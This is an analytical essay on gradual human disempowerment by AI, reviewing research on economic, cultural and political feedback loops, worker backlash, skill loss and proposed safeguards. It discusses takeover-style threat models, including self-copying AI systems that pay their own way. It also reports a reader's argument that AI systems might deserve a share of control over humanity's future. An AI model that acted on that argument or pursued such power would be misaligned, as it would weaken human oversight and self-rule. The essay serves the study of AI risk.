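The argument depends mostly on the claim that societies serve people because they need them. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and any of them can refuse. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. A government with automated weapons would not face such a refusal.

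Kulveit and colleagues offer oil states as a preview, because a government that lives on oil revenue depends less on taxpayers and can more easily ignore them. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, overstates the comparison by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That may be true of Venezuela, but Saudi Arabia and Oman are rich countries whose citizens have generous public services and few political rights. Norway earns a great deal from oil but is democratic. It had elections and strong unions long before it found oil in 1969, and its government still relies on taxing wages. Its history suggests that institutions can survive a windfall if people build them first, though it doesn't show what happens when the state stops needing workers altogether.

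Being needed has never been enough by itself to secure good treatment. Plantation owners in the American South depended on enslaved people and treated them appallingly. Workers benefit from being needed when they can also leave, strike or vote. Some people do well without being needed. Rich countries, for example, spend heavily on pensioners whose work no employer requires. But pensioners vote, and the workers who pay for them have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Nobody knows how well the vote would protect people if almost no voter's work were needed.

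### Relative and absolute disempowerment

For each system, Kulveit and colleagues describe a relative version of disempowerment, in which people still live well, and an absolute one.

| | Relative | Absolute |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People live well on dividends or state payments, while machines direct more and more of the spending | Machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials |
| Culture | Human art flourishes, but AI makes most of what people watch and read | People cannot follow the culture around them, and much of it manipulates them |
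| State | Elections continue, but politicians rely on software to write laws and explain them | The state treats people as a risk to manage and stops any protest before it grows |

A relative loss of influence would be easy to miss, because the economy would grow and public services might improve. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have little influence over the countries they live in even though their artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever.

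The absolute version could happen without hostility. If a data centre can pay more for land and electricity than a farm can, landowners and electricity suppliers will sell to the data centre. A government could stop them with a planning law, so this version also requires a government that is no longer willing or able to do so.

### From profits to weaker limits

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the state would correct the economy, because companies can use their wealth to influence the state. For example, a firm replaces staff with software and spends some of the extra profit on lobbyists, campaign donations and advertising. Legislators then relax or delay limits on automation, and the firm automates further. The unions that might have opposed it lose members and income. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape both the law and public opinion.

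AI companies have started to spend money on both sides of the political debate over AI rules. In August 2025 backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a campaign fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports such rules. Federal decisions on state AI laws have been mixed too. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

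A reinforcing loop like this need not run out of control. Suppose firms automate 10 per cent of an industry's jobs, and the lobbying that follows each round lets them automate half as many jobs in the next. The next rounds add 5 percentage points, then 2.5, and the total settles at 20 per cent (10 ÷ (1 − 0.5)). If each automated job led to the automation of more than one other, the process would stop only when there was nothing left to automate. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that the loop exists, but their conclusion depends on its strength, which they do not estimate.

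*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, gives a related account. It contrasts a single decisive catastrophe with a series of smaller harms that weaken society until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived. These harms include manipulation by AI assistants, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights. Her second scenario ends in a visible collapse, while the one Kulveit and colleagues describe could end in an economic boom.

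### Backlash and how far it has got

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes things worse. In both, people watch passively as they lose influence, although people have repeatedly fought back against disruptive technology. He expects some groups to depend on AI companies for their living and defend those companies, while others lose work or freedom and organise against them. He uses "social singularity" to mean the point at which reactions to the expected arrival of advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development.

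His objection lowers the loop's strength. If every automated job also provokes enough protest to save 0.3 of another, the strength in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and automation settles at 12.5 per cent. A loop of strength 1.1, which would otherwise run away, falls to 0.8, and automation settles at 50 per cent.

Workers' past revolts against machines had mixed results. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, lost to troops and a law that made machine-breaking punishable by death. Farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s did better. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, whom Jedlička cites, concluded that the machines did not return on their old scale.

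Recent protests have won most where employers still needed the workers' labour. Hollywood screenwriters won limits on studios' use of AI after a strike in 2023, and video game performers won rules on digital copies of themselves in July 2025, after striking for almost a year. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024, and the contract they ratified in 2025 bars fully automated equipment until 2030. In August 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision to replace 45 call-centre workers with a voice bot, after their union showed that calls were increasing.

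Pew Research Center found in 2025 that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, up from 37 per cent in 2021. States have responded unevenly. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, but two months later California's governor vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying on software alone to dismiss workers.

The backlash hasn't slowed adoption overall. The share of US firms using AI rose from under 4 per cent in autumn 2023 to over 9 per cent in mid-2025, according to the Census Bureau's business survey. The research group Data Center Watch estimated that local opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion worth of data centres in the second quarter of 2025, yet American spending on building them nearly doubled in the year to October 2026. Jedlička concedes that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. Reluctance has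 had a clearer effect on shopping, where AI agents still make very few purchases.

Opposition may also get harder to organise. An essay in The New Republic describes a software engineer who now instructs one agent to write code and another to test it, and who seemed proud of the change. It argues that workers like this cannot unionise, because their jobs disappear before they see themselves as a group. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete first with other people who have AI assistants, and only later with autonomous agents. Those who lose in the first stage may well blame their colleagues more than the software. If protest weakens as workers become easier to replace, the 0.3 in the example shrinks over time, and a loop that had settled could start to run away. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest in the early years.

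### If AI spreads slowly

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives another reason to expect a correction. They distinguish four stages: inventing a method, building products on it, people adopting those products, and firms reorganising around them. The last stage is slow. Factories took about 40 years to benefit much from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and routines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and expect directing and checking AI to become a growing share of human work.

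In November 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published a joint statement with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, who had predicted superhuman AI within a few years. Both groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it could match people at nearly everything, and that such AI would not be normal if it arrived and spread soon. They still disagreed about whether it would arrive and spread that quickly.

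Events since then partly support Narayanan and Kapoor. AI agents have become far better at freelance projects, while most industries outside software have barely begun to use them. But the software industry is evidence that use can catch up with ability within months when firms already work in a way that suits AI.

If AI spread slowly, legislators and unions would have time to respond, but that is consistent with the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, which is gradual by definition. People might even find it harder to resist losing influence over 40 years than losing it quickly, since few would remember having had more.

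### Whether owning the machines would protect people

People without wages could still live on what their machines earn. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues in *Machine Intelligence and Capital* that owners would probably keep their wealth more easily once machines do the work. A firm can own machines and everything they make, whereas workers take part of what they produce as pay and can leave with their skills.

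Millidge (2024) takes the opposite view in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, citing the landed aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, but within 100 to 200 years they had lost their dominance, in many countries peacefully. The new wealth came from factories and railways, which landowners understood poorly, and much of it went to founders who started small and reinvested their profits. Modern investors have a similar problem, because index funds hold today's large companies but hardly any of the start-ups that might replace them.

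A group can become much richer while its share of total wealth shrinks. Suppose the economy doubles ten times, and at each doubling newcomers capture half of the new wealth while the rest goes to existing owners in proportion to their holdings. The original owners' wealth grows by half each time, so they end up about 58 times as rich, but their share of the total falls from 100 per cent to under 6 per cent (1.5¹⁰ ÷ 2¹⁰ ≈ 0.056).

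Humanity as a whole would lose its share in this way only if the newcomers were machines that own property. If they were human founders, wealth would only move from some people to others. Software cannot currently own property in its own right, and even the AI-run companies that Arbel and colleagues propose would have human owners. Millidge therefore wants to prevent AI systems that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs. He sees little commercial reason to build them, because a firm would rather have an agent that follows its owner's wishes.

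Owners can also lose control long before they lose their property. A company's managers already know far more about it than its shareholders, and Millidge expects that gap to widen when the managers are AI systems that think faster than any investor. One reader of his essay replied that the comparison with aristocrats fails if engineers learn to make AI reliably serve its owners, because aristocrats would have done much better if their share of the industrialists had worked only to enrich them. How well ownership protected people would then depend on how reliably AI served them.

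Property also needs a state to enforce it. Between 1947 and 1950 Japan's government, under American occupation, bought most of the country's rented farmland at prices that inflation had made almost worthless, and sold it to the tenants. The landlords could do little, because the country needed rice and the tenants could grow it without landlords. A public that lived on dividends would be in the landlords' position, except that it would have most of the votes. Millidge expects people's political power to last longer than their economic power. Votes would therefore protect people better than shares, provided that elections still determine what the government does.

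### What would make the loss permanent

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over society's direction and have no realistic way to restore it. A failure to recover by some date doesn't prove that they never will, so anyone who predicts a permanent loss has to explain what blocks each way of regaining influence. For example, a town that lets software plan its buses hasn't permanently lost control of them as long as residents can elect a new council, the council can cancel the contract, and somebody can still write a timetable.

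People may be unable to win back influence if they have lost the skills to do the work themselves. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a learner who delegates more whenever the AI does better than she does, and who loses skill when she doesn't practise. She ends up either fully skilled and working alone, or with no skill and delegating everything. Skill ranges from 0 to 1. With the default settings, where the AI's skill is 0.5, a learner who starts out exactly as good as the AI becomes fully dependent if she initially delegates more than a third of her tasks. If both have a skill of 0.8, the limit is only about 11 per cent. A learner who always delegates a fixed 20 per cent keeps two thirds of the maximum skill, however good the AI gets.

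*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) applies a similar model to whole societies. In its simulations, average human capability settles at 0.59 when AI reaches 85 per cent of expert ability and at 0.16 when AI reaches 90 per cent. Requiring people to do 20 per cent of tasks unaided preserves 92 per cent more capability than the baseline. By the paper's measure, which relies on exam and coding tests, GPT-4 had passed 85 per cent in March 2023.

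The evidence behind the model is thin. Park and colleagues base the rate of forgetting on single results, such as a 17 per cent drop in unaided exam scores after students practised with GPT-4. They also fit the model to school mathematics scores in 15 countries, but use internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation. Much else happened in those countries between 2003 and 2022, including school closures during the pandemic.

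Park and colleagues call total dependence almost irreversible because people with no skill learn very slowly. But in their own equation, learning speeds up as skill returns, so recovery is faster than this suggests if people stop delegating. With an illustrative learning rate of 0.1 a year, society needs about 46 years to go from zero to half of its full capability, compared with the 1,000 years implied by the paper's rule of thumb. Starting from a quarter, it needs about 11 years. The greater obstacle in the model is persuading people to stop delegating, because the AI is better than they are throughout the early years of relearning.

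Skills have come back faster when someone kept teaching them. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and resumed in 2015, partly out of fear that an enemy could disable satellite navigation. It had help from the Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching it. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) describes how AI could shrink this kind of reserve, since firms that use it in place of junior staff save money now but train fewer of the experts they will need later.

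Institutions can also lose the ability to recover. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes governments that move money and analysts from long-term work to each new crisis. The experts leave, and rebuilding their teams then has to compete for funds with the next emergency and with AI that already seems to do the job. In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity reaches the point of no return in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 with standard safeguards. These estimates follow from the model's assumptions, not from data on any government, but the mechanism will be familiar to anyone who has seen a ministry cut its planning unit.

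### Whether losing primacy would be bad

Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* quotes a description of one possible future without human primacy as "a more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway". In it, everyone lives better than ever, but people without capital have no chance of affecting the wider world, and most ambition is confined to local social life.

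*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises Bales's account of human disempowerment in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* as three possibilities: AI systems exercise power over people, undermine people's ability to get what they want, or play the main part in deciding humanity's future. The rich and static Norway fits the third possibility, and perhaps neither of the others.

The case for accepting that future starts from how little influence most people have now. A garment worker in Dhaka who works 60 hours a week has one vote among more than a hundred million and no say over her hours. In that future, she would lose very little influence and gain free time, better health and an education for her children. Asking her to refuse so that humanity could keep directing the economy would mean asking her to give up these gains to preserve a power that other people exercise.

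One reader of Millidge's essay went further, arguing that sophisticated AI systems might deserve a share of control over the future, just as children do. Another reader replied that people who change their values to suit whoever wins could approve of any takeover. This is a good reply, but it doesn't settle whether AI systems have interests that count.

Self-rule protects people's comfort. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that whoever controls the payments people depend on cuts them off. The chance that the payments last a century is about 37 per cent (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and people without influence could do nothing to restore them. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the kindness depends on the master's mood. People also care about more than their own comfort. They disagree about how to treat animals, how much wilderness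 to keep and what to teach children, and a future in which their arguments changed nothing would be a loss even if nobody went hungry.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* holds that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. Airline passengers choose their destination without flying the aeroplane, and can choose a different one next time. The garment worker could have her time back and still vote on such choices, so the case for freedom from work doesn't require giving up the power to change course. The arguments do conflict when using that power makes people worse off, for example if voters overruled an AI-drafted health budget that would have saved more lives. Someone who cares only about welfare would then let the AI decide. Someone who values self-rule would accept some avoidable deaths,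 as democracies already do when they let voters reject expert advice.

### What could protect people's influence

Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop gradual disempowerment. They first suggest that governments could track the share of GDP that AI produces, the share of major corporate decisions it makes, and how much it spends without supervision. Governments could also track how complex laws have become, as a sign of whether people can still follow them. Some of these figures also change for other reasons, just as labour's share of income was falling long before modern AI. A more direct test would be to measure how long a new law or court order takes to change what an automated system does. Legislators could also decide in advance what happens when a measure passes a limit, as stock exchanges do with circuit breakers. For example, if software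 decided more than a set share of benefit claims without review, the agency would have to hire reviewers before automating any more.

To help win back influence, measurement would have to change how people work. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* reports a proposal by Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, for "strategic friction", meaning planned steps that require a person to take part. Such steps catch errors and keep people's skills in use. They also take time, so they would probably last only if rules required them of every firm.

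Taxes on machine income could replace lost wages. *Position* proposes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write, and argues that governments should pass it while they still have a reason to care about citizens. That timing makes sense if the argument about states is right. But it would be a crude way to tax income. At $1 per million tokens, the tax on a job that used 50 million tokens would be $50, whether the job was worth $60 or $60,000.

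Kulveit and colleagues point out that a tax would also leave people who no longer depended on employers dependent on the state, which would gain power over them just as it stopped needing their taxes. Alaska's oil fund, a small version of this arrangement, has paid every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. The state constitution protects the fund but not the dividend. In 2016 the governor halved the payment to about $1,000 to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. A constitutional right to the payment would be harder to take away.

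Stronger democratic processes would help people to defend such rights. In 2016 and 2017 Ireland asked 99 randomly chosen citizens to study abortion law, which politicians had avoided for decades. They recommended reform, and 66 per cent of voters approved it in 2018. The process took about 18 months, a reasonable time for constitutional change but far too slow for a market that changes every week. Kulveit and colleagues suggest faster procedures, and AI delegates that would represent people's interests at machine speed. A delegate would have to serve the voter rather than the company that built it, or it would give that company more influence. Sahoo would instead protect slow decision-making, by guaranteeing the budgets of long-term institutions and reserving some decisions for human deliberation even when AI is quicker.

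Countries that accept these costs may fall behind those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard limits on AI as stopgaps unless governments agree on them internationally. They also warn that firms will try harder to get around limits that cost them more.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, would build the protection into the AI. They give it the goal of maintaining people's power, which they measure by how many possible goals each person could reach. The AI doesn't need to know what anyone actually wants. With their suggested settings, one person's power is

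power = log₂(sum over all possible goals of chance²)

where "chance" is the probability of reaching the goal, reduced if it takes a long time. Someone who can certainly reach any one of four goals has a power of 2. Someone with an even chance at each of eight goals has a power of only 1, because the measure favours options people can rely on.

The AI then combines everyone's scores, giving the most weight to the weakest people. In one version of the formula, two people with 2 each have a combined score of 1, while one person with 4 and another with 0 have a combined score of about −0.09. Making a powerful owner even more powerful therefore adds almost nothing. Heitzig and Potham argue that an AI with this goal would tend to follow orders, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes, since each keeps people's options open.

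So far this is only theory, with tests to follow in a companion paper. An AI that pursued the goal would need a good model of how people behave and what its actions lead to, and a mistake in either could make it protect options that nobody values. It would also need a buyer, and a shop owner choosing between an AI manager that maximised her profit and one that protected the choices of her staff and customers would probably choose the first, unless the law required the second or her customers insisted on it.
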